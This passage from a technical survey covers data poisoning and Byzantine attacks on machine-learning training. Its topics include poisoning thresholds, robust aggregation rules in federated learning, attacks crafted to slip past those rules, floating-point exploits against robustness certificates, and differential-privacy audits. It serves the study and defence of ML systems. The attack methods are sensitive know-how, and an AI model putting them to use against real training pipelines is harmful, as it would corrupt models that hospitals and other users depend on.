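Clipping also roughly halved the damage to the two MNIST networks. For the convolutional network, 100% poison is slightly above the reported threshold of 0.98, and the clipped attack caused a drop of 13.32 points, compared with the 24.78 points the target would have caused. Limiting the inputs can only make a target harder to reach, so τ is still a valid lower bound wherever the theorem proves one, but a poisoning budget above τ may no longer be enough to reach the target.

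With 10% poison, a defender who rejected out-of-range images would recover about 37 points, while one who used only Sever would recover 4. Sever helped most at 3%, where the unclipped attack has to rely on a few extreme examples. Lu and colleagues also tried removing influential data points and training on perturbed data, but neither defence recovered even one point from the unclipped attack.

These runs are weak tests of Sever because Gradient Canceling is not adapted to it. Lu and colleagues also don't calculate how much poisoning Sever should withstand, so the results can't confirm or refute its guarantee.

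Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address accuracy directly in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which studies the most harmful attack at a given budget when the clean data come from Gaussian distributions. They prove that linear classifiers can resist poisoning without any defence if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the set of permitted poisoned points is small. For a defender worried about accuracy, the worst damage at a given budget is more useful to know, because it covers every set of parameters the attacker might aim for.

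### Later uses of the threshold and the attack

Many developers now take a network someone else trained, freeze it, and train only a final linear layer on its features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran Gradient Canceling in this setting on CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. The trainable part is a linear classifier, as in the original theory, but the attacker has to produce the required features by supplying images.

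With 3% poison, inserting harmful features directly reduced accuracy by 36.61 points, almost exactly as much as overwriting the final layer did. Supplying unrestricted images lowered it by 29.54 points. When the images had to stay in the valid range and resemble clean ones, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points.

That last figure partly reflects a weak search. In a second setting, where the frozen network came from a different data set, restricted Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 4.40 points. A new attack, which also penalized straying from clean images, first found harmful features and then looked for images to match them. It lowered accuracy by 21.53 points. The 2024 paper reports no values of τ, so its results can't show whether anything changes at the threshold.

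Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, calculated τ for attacks that aim to change the prediction for a single CIFAR-10 image. They used the many-class formula, and their target was the clean model after one training step just large enough to give the image the class the attacker wanted. For each true class, they compared the wrong classes that were hardest and easiest to induce. The average thresholds ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, and the attacks had a budget of 1%, so these comparisons did not test budgets below these averages.

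They tested whether a higher τ goes with a harder attack. For eight of the ten true classes, all but dogs and horses, the harder target class had the higher average τ. If τ were unrelated to difficulty, eight or more matches would still happen about 5% of the time. Average τ is also a poor guide to difficulty across different true classes. Attacks that turned ships into their easiest target class had an average τ of 0.23% and succeeded 93% of the time, while attacks that turned horses into their hardest had an average τ of 0.08% and succeeded 69% of the time.

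For dogs, Xu and colleagues also tried altering smaller shares of the training images. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on dogs that clean models often misclassified during training and 26% of the time on those they classified most reliably. The average thresholds for dogs were 0.10% for the hardest class and 0.25% for the easiest, so many attacks probably succeeded at or below the threshold calculated for their target. Here too, any parameters that misclassify the image are enough for an attacker, and those reached by a single training step may not be the ones that require the least poisoning.

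The threshold does not apply to an attacker who can change the poison during training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the current parameters and supplies new poisoned examples at every step. The attacker chooses a harmful gradient and searches for images that produce a similar one. With as little as 1% poison, this reduced neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 to the accuracy of random guessing. Reachability requires the gradient to cancel over one fixed mixture of data, but this attacker keeps changing the mixture and does not need training to settle.

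## Tested breakdown points in distributed training

A Byzantine worker can also send a new harmful update at every step of training, without finding data that would produce it. The server defends against this with robust aggregation, a rule for combining the workers' updates that limits how far a few of them can move the result. Much of this work concerns federated learning, in which hospitals or phone users train on their own data and send only updates to the server.

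### Combining the updates

Suppose seven workers each send one number to a server. Five honest workers send 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which have a mean of 4, and two Byzantine workers each send 1,000. The server is configured for up to two Byzantine workers but has no information about which ones they are.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all seven numbers | 288.6 |
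| Trimmed mean | Drops the two smallest and two largest, then averages the rest | 5 |
| Median | Takes the middle number | 5 |
| Krum | Picks the number with the smallest total distance to its five nearest, counting itself | 4 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | Replaces each number with the average of its five nearest, counting itself, then takes the median | 4 |

Real updates contain one number for each model parameter. The trimmed mean and median treat each parameter separately, while Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing use the distances between whole updates.

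No aggregation rule can limit the error once half of the workers are Byzantine, for much the same reason that translation-equivariant estimators break down at one half. If five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send 100, either group could be the honest one, and the gap between them could be any size. If six of the ten are honest and all send the same number, the majority value is the honest one.

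Honest workers send similar updates if their data are similar. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every worker's data come from one distribution, so honest updates differ only by chance. Hospitals with different patients will send different updates however much data they have, and this lowers the maximum breakdown point below one half.

### How differing data lowers the limit

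Allouah and colleagues measure the disagreement between honest workers with two numbers, G and B. Let $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of honest worker i's loss at parameters θ, and let $\nabla L_H(\theta)$ be the average over the set H of honest workers. The condition is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

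The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. B, introduced earlier, limits its growth, and G limits the spread at the honest workers' best parameters, where the average gradient is zero. In one of the paper's examples, two workers have gradients θ and 0. The average is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, the square of the average, so B = 1 is enough. Earlier theory allowed only G, and no fixed G could cover this example because the spread grows without limit with θ.

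The threshold of 1/(2 + B²) comes from the two scenarios described earlier, with f workers favouring the parameters z, f favouring 0 and the other n − 2f nearly indifferent. Suppose the group at z is honest. Its f members send some gradient g, and the indifferent workers send almost nothing. The honest average is then fg/(n − f), and the spread works out as

$$\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}\lVert g\rVert^2 = \frac{n-2f}{f}\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2.$$

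If B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, the condition permits this arrangement however large g is, so z can be arbitrarily far from 0 and the server's error is unlimited. Rearranging the inequality gives f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). For example, with nine workers and f = 3, three honest workers send g and three send almost nothing. The spread then equals the squared average, so B = 1 is enough for the error to be unlimited when one third of the workers are corrupted.

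Harm starts well below the threshold. Allouah and colleagues prove that for some problems in the class, the error of any algorithm is at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

With 30 workers and B = 1, this minimum is 21 times larger for nine Byzantine workers than for three, although both counts are below the threshold of ten. An experimenter who defines failure as a fixed loss of accuracy should therefore expect failure before the threshold.

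#### What known rules guarantee

To prove that an algorithm succeeds, Allouah and colleagues give each aggregation rule a robustness coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates must never exceed κ times their spread. Gradient descent with such a rule has bounded error if κB² is below 1. No rule can have a κ smaller than f/(n − 2f), and a rule with that κ would guarantee bounded error for any f/n below 1/(2 + B²).

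No known rule reaches this value, and the proved coefficients are much larger. For Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, give a κ of at most 56f/(n − 2f). The guarantee therefore holds only up to a Byzantine fraction of 1/(2 + 56B²), which is 1.7% of workers when B = 1. The impossibility theorem begins at 33% for the same B, and neither theorem covers this rule between those two fractions.

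### The MNIST test

Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction on logistic regression with a tenth of MNIST. Each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit, the most extreme split of the data. They added between one and nine Byzantine workers, which sent their updates with the sign reversed, and trained for 500 steps. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing, then combined the updates using the trimmed mean, median, Krum or geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates).

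All four rules failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The older limit of one half does not explain why they failed so early. But the experiments did not test a fraction of exactly one quarter, because each added worker also increased the total.

| Byzantine workers | Share of all workers | B² for which 1/(2 + B²) equals this share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 16.7% | 4 |
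| 3 of 13 | 23.1% | 2.33 |
| 4 of 14 | 28.6% | 1.5 |
| 5 of 15 | 33.3% | 1 |

If training survived three Byzantine workers and failed with four, any B² from 1.5 to 2.33 would fit. According to an appendix, though, training failed "even before" a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. If three were enough to cause the failure, B² would have to be higher than 2.33.

To test whether the theory predicted the failure, we need an estimate of B from the honest data alone. Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B only for a separate comparison of error bounds. They measured the honest gradients at 101 points on a line between the trained parameters and a distant point. For each number of Byzantine workers f, they tried 100 values of B² between 0 and (n − 2f)/f and kept the one that gave the smallest error bound.

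This procedure can't predict a breakdown, because B² is never set above (n − 2f)/f, the value at which f Byzantine workers would reach the threshold. The threshold is therefore always at or above the number of Byzantine workers being tested. The ten honest workers were the same throughout, yet B² could be as high as 9 with one Byzantine worker and no higher than 0.11 with nine. The paper doesn't report which values were chosen.

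A more basic difficulty is that the same data can satisfy the condition with many pairs of G and B. Because pixel values are bounded, the gradients of logistic regression can differ by only a bounded amount, so a large enough G satisfies the condition with B = 0. The formula then gives a threshold of one half. Allouah and colleagues computed such a G for this problem, but the resulting error bound was too large to be useful. A threshold well below one half and a threshold of one half with a huge permitted error can therefore both be correct for this data set.

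The experiment shows that four rules break well before half of the workers are Byzantine when each worker has a different digit. This is compatible with the theorem but doesn't confirm the number 1/(2 + B²). The four results are also less independent than they look, because every rule was applied after the same mixing step and faced the same attack.

### The least-squares test

Least-squares regression allows a better comparison because the constants can be calculated. Allouah and colleagues gave each of 20 honest workers a single data point, added 1 to 19 Byzantine workers, and ran four attacks against the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing. They compared the final training error with an upper bound proportional to κ/μ, where μ measures the smallest curvature of the honest workers' average loss.

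The bound followed the observed error closely when few workers were Byzantine, and the two curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. When more than a quarter were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so even a server that did no training would have satisfied it. Allouah and colleagues think this is an artefact of the proof and that the bound is meaningful only up to a constant factor. The similar figure in the MNIST test is not evidence of a common threshold, because it marked the point where training failed rather than where the bound stopped being informative.

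The bound also depended partly on the attacks it was compared with, because its κ was the largest ratio of aggregation error to honest spread that occurred during the attacked runs.

For this kind of problem, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss, so B can be calculated without running an attack. Substituting this into the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 2L/μ), which can't exceed one third. If L is ten times μ, the threshold is 4.8%. They calculated μ for the regression test but did not report a predicted breakdown point.

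In a smaller run on the same data set, training converged with seven honest workers and three Byzantine ones. The formula gives a threshold above 30% only if L/μ is below 1.17, which is unlikely when each worker holds one data point. So training probably converged above the calculated threshold. That wouldn't contradict the theorem, but it would make the formula a poor predictor of when this system breaks down.

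### Guarantees that leave room for harm

An aggregation rule can satisfy its guarantee at every step and still let an attacker ruin the model. This is because the coefficient κ limits the error only relative to the spread of the honest updates, which can be very large in a model with many parameters.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each one with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 apart. If an attacker submits the honest average with one parameter shifted by 900, that update is only about 1,345 from each honest update. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum may well select it even though one parameter is badly wrong.

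Bulyan, a rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, deals with this by selecting updates with Krum and then trimming extreme values separately for each parameter. Malkani notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) that Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers to tolerate f attackers, while Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3, so the attackers Bulyan can tolerate are always less than a quarter of the workers.

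Trimming doesn't help if no single value is extreme. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that makes limited changes to many parameters, and reports that it evaded all existing defences. For each parameter, the Byzantine workers send the honest average minus a small multiple z of the standard deviation.

Suppose the honest average in our example is 0.1 for every parameter, and κ is 0.1. Under the guarantee, the output can be up to 316 away from the honest average, whose length is 100. If the attacker spreads that error evenly, the average for each parameter shifts by 0.32, from 0.1 to −0.22. The model then moves in the wrong direction in every parameter, even though the rule still satisfies its guarantee.

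Malkani found a milder version of this harm in a network of four hospitals that predicts heart disease. With z = 1, the attack did the least average damage of those tested. It hardly affected the honest hospital with the lowest accuracy under plain averaging, but under the median that hospital's accuracy fell by 9.5 points. One attacker among four is below the median's limit, so neither the theory nor the average accuracy would have indicated a problem.

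The choice of z also needed care, because the original attack calculates it from the number of workers, and the result is zero for four or six hospitals with one attacker. The attacker would then send the exact average of all the updates and do no harm. Anyone who used the published formula without checking it would have counted every rule as having survived.

### Arbitrary updates and poisoned data

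The limits so far apply to workers that can send any update. Many real attackers can only corrupt the data, and their machines then compute updates from it correctly. Whether this makes these attackers weaker depends on how the model is trained.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that the two kinds of attack are equivalent in personalised federated learning. In this setting, each user trains a local model, the server maintains a global model, and a penalty on the distance between the two keeps them similar. Users send the server the gradient of this penalty, which pulls the global model towards their local models.

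The proof turns an attack on the updates into an attack on the data in two steps. First, if the attacker's gradients converge, a fixed local model would eventually have the same effect. Second, the attacker has to make ordinary training produce that model. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes working backwards from the desired model by generating random inputs and labeling them as that model would. With enough of this data, training recovers the model, and the global model ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

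The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and gradients that converge. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough consistent data gets their preferred model back, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear regression and classification. Under these conditions, impossibility results for Byzantine workers also apply to users who can only poison data.

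The equivalence holds when the attacker's budget is counted in malicious users. It doesn't bound the number of examples each one needs, although Farhadkhani and colleagues report that their experimental attack needed very few.

Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and a tenth user wants to move the global model to 10. If the penalty is the squared distance between the local and global models, the global model is the average of the local ones, so the attacker labels their data to produce a local model of 100. If the penalty is the plain distance, the global model is the median and stays at 0. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a smoothed version of the plain distance prevented arbitrary manipulation in their experiments.

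#### When plain averaging does better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The attackers it considers change only labels, as users might when they mark spam as legitimate email, and otherwise follow the training procedure. If the honest workers' data differ enough, plain averaging has a smaller guaranteed error than the leading robust rules, and no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This holds whatever fraction of the workers has poisoned labels.

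Suppose eight honest workers have gradients of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 and 8, with a mean of 3. A ninth worker has poisoned labels and sends 0. The mean of all nine is 2.67, an error of 0.33. The median is 0, an error of 3, because it ignores the three honest workers whose data differ from the majority's. If the ninth worker could send −1,000 instead, the mean would be −108 and the median would still be 0.

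Plain averaging is therefore safe only if something limits what a poisoned worker can send. Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned worker's gradient is always within a distance A of the honest average. The error in the mean is then at most A times the poisoned share of the workers, which is 3 × 1/9 in the example. They prove that the assumption holds for softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) and support it with experiments for neural networks. In their tests, which included 10% poisoned workers, averaging did better than the robust rules.

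The two theorems are compatible because workers send different quantities in each setting. In Peng and colleagues' training, a worker sends the gradient of its own data, and changing labels can move that gradient only by a limited amount. In the personalised setting, a user sends a pull towards their local model, which has no limit when the penalty is squared. Farhadkhani and colleagues also let attackers invent inputs, whereas Peng and colleagues leave the inputs clean.

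The thresholds of one half and 1/(2 + B²) apply to unlimited errors caused by arbitrary updates. When workers have poisoned labels and bounded gradients, the error of plain averaging grows steadily with the number of attackers but never becomes unlimited, even when attackers are the majority. Label-flipping experiments therefore test a different threat model from the one these thresholds assume.

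### Assuming the wrong number of attackers

To use the trimmed mean, the server must set how many values to drop, but it rarely knows how many of the n workers are Byzantine. Chen and colleagues study the case where the assumed number, a, differs from the true number, f. If a is less than f, the error can be unbounded. If a is at least f, the worst-case error for the best rules is proportional to a/(n − f − a), which increases with a.

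The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 16 workers, with the trimmed mean and either no attackers or four attackers who sent random noise. The table shows accuracy when the workers had very different data and when they had similar data.

| Assumed attackers | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
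| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, accuracy jumps when the assumed number rises from three to four, as the theory predicts. Random guessing would give 10%, so a server set for three attackers but facing four learned little or nothing from the training data when the workers' data differed. Training broke down with a quarter of the workers attacking, even though the trimmed mean can in principle withstand almost half. A measured breakdown point for this rule may therefore depend more on the assumed number of attackers than on the rule itself.

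Guarding against attackers lowers accuracy when the workers' data differ. A server set up to tolerate seven attackers lost 22 points of accuracy when there were none. If failure is defined as accuracy below 45%, that server fails even with a poisoning budget of zero.

In one comparison, with different data and four assumed attackers, the formula's worst-case error should rise from 4/12 to 4/8 when four attackers appear, but accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.6%. The trimmed mean was probably discarding the attackers' noise instead of honest values. Random noise is a weak attack, so these runs show convincingly that underestimating the number of attackers is dangerous, but not that a correct estimate is safe.

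### When workers come and go

Phones and satellites are often offline, so the workers in one round of training may be a small sample of the network. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) calculates how often such a sample contains too many attackers. It considers 200 workers, 15% of them Byzantine, and a rule that needs the Byzantine share in each round to stay below 33%.

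If each worker has a 2% chance of taking part in a round, about four workers participate on average, and 21% of non-empty rounds cross the limit. Over ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one crossing is about 90%. The paper reports the same 21% for a participation rate of 3%, but its formula gives about 16%. The formula matched the paper's simulated rounds, as expected, because the simulation draws workers the way the formula assumes.

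A round can cross the limit without breaking the model. With three participants, a single attacker crosses 33%, yet the median of three numbers still lies within the range of the two honest ones. Using the median's own limit of one half, the formula predicts that about 10% of rounds will exceed it at 2% participation. Maric and Abbas also simulated training for 300 rounds with the median and attackers who reversed their updates. The squared error in the parameters levelled off near 0.01 at 3% participation and fell below 0.001 at 30%. Low participation made the error about ten times larger, but training did not collapse.

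They recommend skipping rounds with fewer than eight participants, or saving updates until eight have arrived. In their simulations, both measures removed the spikes in the error, and saving updates avoided most of the delay. Some risk remains because a random group of eight still has a 10% chance of being more than 33% Byzantine and a 2% chance of being at least half Byzantine.

Attackers who choose when to take part are more dangerous. If Byzantine workers participate four times as often as honest ones, their expected share of the participants rises from 15% to about 41%. An experiment that reports only the attackers' share of the whole network would not show this increase.

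### Hospitals with unequal data

Counting workers can also be misleading when some hold far more data than others. Malkani tested aggregation rules on medical data split as it was among real hospitals. One data set contains photographs of skin lesions from six centres, the largest of which has 53.4% of the training images.

Many federated systems weight each update by the amount of data behind it. A weighted median picks the value at which the cumulative weight reaches one half, so in a network of six centres where the largest has 53.4% of the weight, that centre always decides the result. If it is malicious, it controls the model, although one attacker in six is only 17% of the workers, well below half. Even without an attack, the other five centres gained almost nothing from taking part, since leaving the network lowered accuracy on their own patients by at most 0.7 points.

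When a large hospital attacks, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. Malkani separated the effect of losing the data from the effect of the attack by training a control without the hospital, using the same random choices for the other hospitals. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the largest skin-lesion centre attacked. Centered clipping is a rule that pulls updates closer to a reference point when they are too far from it.

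| Rule | Loss from missing data | Further loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Weighted geometric median | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Centered clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted centered clipping | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | 12.1 | 3.0 |

With one attacking centre, the unweighted median lost 11.3 points, which counts as failure if the threshold is a ten-point loss. But 7.5 of those points would have been lost even if the centre had left instead of attacking, and no aggregation rule can replace its data. The weighted median fell to roughly the accuracy of random guessing. The weighted trimmed mean avoided this because it chooses which values to drop by counting centres and applies the weights only to the values that remain.

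A rule could also meet the conditions on the number of workers and still not be useful. Six centres are enough for Krum to tolerate one attacker, but its accuracy without any attack was 23%, compared with 50% for plain averaging, because Krum uses a single centre's update at each step.

Weighting also increased the damage when no hospital had a majority of the patients. In a network of six regions predicting breast-cancer survival, the largest region held 28.6% of the training patients. An attack by that region lowered the geometric median's score by 6.9 points without weights and 14.5 points with them, on a scale where 100 means ranking every pair of patients correctly.

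## Explaining a mismatch, and checking an apparent match

An attack may break a system within its certified budget, a system may survive far beyond a threshold, or the predicted and observed numbers may agree. Each result has several possible causes, and an experimenter can test most of them separately.

### When a system fails within its certified budget

Checking a proof takes time, so it makes sense to rule out the cheaper explanations first.

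1. Compare the poisoned training set with the clean one, record by record, and count the differences in the certificate's units, in which one replacement may count as two changes.
2. Check that the threat model permits every change, including any change to the test input.
3. Test the proof's assumptions on the system itself. For Deep Partition Aggregation, insert one example, retrain, and confirm that at most one of the models has changed.
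4. If the guarantee is probabilistic, repeat the experiment with new seeds, alongside never-poisoned controls, and compare the number of failures with the number it allows.
5. Recompute the certificate with arithmetic that keeps track of rounding errors.
6. Compare the code with the algorithm in the proof, then run it on a problem small enough to try every permitted attack.

If the attack still succeeds after all this, the proof may be wrong. It helps to keep removing training examples, as long as the attack still works, until the case is small enough to work through by hand.

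### Certificates that don't cover the training data

Many certificates protect a trained model against changes to a test input and assume that the training data are sound. In the most common form of randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to a test image many times and takes the most frequent prediction. If the leading class gets a share $p_A$ of these votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the prediction is safe against any change to the image smaller than

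$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the certified radius r is 0.58. If poisoned training data change the shares to 94% and 6%, the radius falls to 0.39. The prediction is the same and the new certificate is valid, but its radius is a third smaller.

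Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack to shrink the certified radii of one class. It makes imperceptible changes to that class's training images and leaves their labels unchanged. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack could reduce the class's average certified radius by more than 30%, even when the victim used training methods meant to produce large radii.

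An ordinary accuracy test could have missed the problem. Poison that Mehra and colleagues optimised against standard training cut accuracy on the target class of CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the victim trained on noisy images instead, the same poison reduced accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. An experimenter who ran only this test might have concluded that noisy training protects against poisoning in general.

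An experimenter can catch this kind of mismatch by computing the certificate for two models, one trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data. If the certified radius is smaller for the poisoned model, the certificate depends on training data that it doesn't protect.

### Rounding errors

Proofs use exact real numbers, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) × 10 comes out very slightly above 3. A program that rounds this up to a whole number to find how many records an attacker needs will report 4 when the right answer is 3.

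Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited floating-point rounding errors in certificates for test inputs. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the certified distance, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values to see whether any crosses it. If the certificates were sound, the attack would never succeed, except with the small failure probability that randomised smoothing allows.

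| Certificate, tested on MNIST | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Exact formula for linear classifiers | Up to 23.2% |
| β-CROWN, a neural network verifier | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer solver, ordinary network | 15.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | Up to 21.1% |

Part of this success comes from how Jin and colleagues measured the attack. They calculated the size of each change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic too, which can round it down to just inside the radius. When they required the true size to be within the radius, a test they applied only to linear classifiers, success fell to at most 0.16%. It was still above zero for 11 of the 45 classifiers, so rounding in the certificates also contributed.

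Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably fix the error, because its size depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier whose certificate is still wrong after subtracting 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, and reporting the lower limit. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero, and from about 5% to zero under the stricter test.

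They didn't test poisoning certificates, some of which are less vulnerable to rounding errors than others. Deep Partition Aggregation compares whole numbers of votes, which a computer can do exactly. The mixed-integer programs that certify small models against poisoning are more vulnerable, because solvers usually accept answers that violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

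Differential privacy offers a way to test an implementation by measuring the quantity that its proof bounds. Rearranging Ma and colleagues' bound on poisoning shows that if changing k records raises the probability of some outcome from p to q, the true ε must satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

Suppose a developer claims that ε is 0.1, and ten poisoned records raise a failure rate from 1% to 50%. The measured lower bound on ε is 0.39, so the claim is false.

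In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used poisoning attacks in this way to audit DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks privately. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds noise. The researchers trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, counted how often models in each group showed the effect of the poison, and used the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for those two rates.

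The number of runs limits what such an audit can show. With 500 models in each group and one poisoned record, even a perfect attack can only establish that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence. Showing in the same way that ε is at least 10 would take about 117,000 models in each group. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a procedure that needs fewer runs because it uses knowledge of the particular privacy mechanism.

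#### A proof that the code didn't implement

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a training method. Its open-source implementation reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, apparently beating the state of the art by a factor of 30. The researchers trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image, then checked how often a model's loss on that image fell below a fixed threshold.

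This happened for 174 of the models trained without the image and 4,922 of those trained with it. If the claimed guarantee had held, adding the image could have raised the count from 174 to only about 216, apart from sampling error. After allowing for that error, Tramèr and colleagues found that ε was at least 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value. Under the claimed guarantee, an increase this large should have required at least 16 added images, but a single image produced it.

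The fault was in the code that set the amount of noise. Training averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's gradient had already been divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much one example could affect the update, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

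Checking the length of a batch's gradient against its upper limit would also have found the error, with much less compute. The limit is the batch size times the largest contribution the code allows for one example, and the gradient in this implementation exceeded it. The audit could also have been far smaller, since 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

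Tramèr and colleagues chose the mislabelled image by trying 25 candidates and chose the loss threshold in another preliminary run. They then discarded those models and trained new ones, so their choices couldn't inflate the final result.

Passing an audit wouldn't have shown that the code was correct, because another image might still have exposed a leak. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) also argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on software that chains many components together. It proposes a "privacy debugger" for developers that uses information from inside the program as well.

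### When a system survives beyond a threshold

If a model survives poisoning, the attack may have been weak, the bound may have been loose, or the data set may have been hard to poison. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the attack, the bound, or the data set one at a time.

#### Is the attack weak?

The quickest test is to run the attack with the protection removed. If DP-SGD clips gradients but adds no noise, the proof gives no finite ε. Without noise, Jagielski and colleagues measured an ε of at most 0.11 using an ordinary backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Low readings from the same attack with noise added would therefore not have been evidence of privacy.

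They designed an attack that copes better with clipping by placing the poison along the direction in which the clean data vary least, so that even a short gradient stands out. When all models started from the same parameters and training added no noise, this attack reached 4.54, the maximum possible with 500 runs.

#### Is the bound loose?

A proof often covers conditions that an ordinary test doesn't. For example, the analysis of DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters, even ones the attacker knows. The table shows how the best measured ε for a small network on Fashion-MNIST changed when Jagielski and colleagues made the starting parameters more random.

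| Proved ε | Fixed start | Standard random start | More random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| No finite bound | 4.54 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

When the proved ε is 16, it is about 7 times the measured value with fixed starting parameters and 100 times with the most random ones. The proof is the same in both cases. Random starting parameters may provide real protection that the proof doesn't account for, or they may only make this attack less effective, and these runs can't distinguish the two.

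Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the worst starting parameters they could find. When the proved bound on ε was 10, they measured 7.21 on 1,000 MNIST records and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 records. Unless the MNIST measurement was a statistical fluke, no proof that covers every starting point could lower the bound for that set-up below 7.21. The large gaps in earlier audits were therefore a poor guide to how much the bound could be tightened.

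On the full data sets, the same procedure measured only 6.48 and 4.96. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), which audits four published training methods, uses small data sets because they are more likely to reveal the maximum leak. The auditing method can also cause a gap. Audits based on a single training run need much less compute, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports evidence that they fall short of the true ε for some algorithms, even in the limit.

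#### Is the data set hard to poison?

Some data sets resist poisoning even when the model has no defence. Suya and colleagues ran four strong attacks on undefended linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage varied greatly between data sets.

To explain this, they measured three properties of the data along the direction the clean classifier uses to separate the classes:

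- the distance between the centres of the two classes
- the spread within each class
- the range in which the attacker may place poisoned points

The table gives Suya and colleagues' results for support vector machines. Enron appears twice because they also tested a version without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

| Data | Error without poison | Added error, in points | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ permitted range |
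|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
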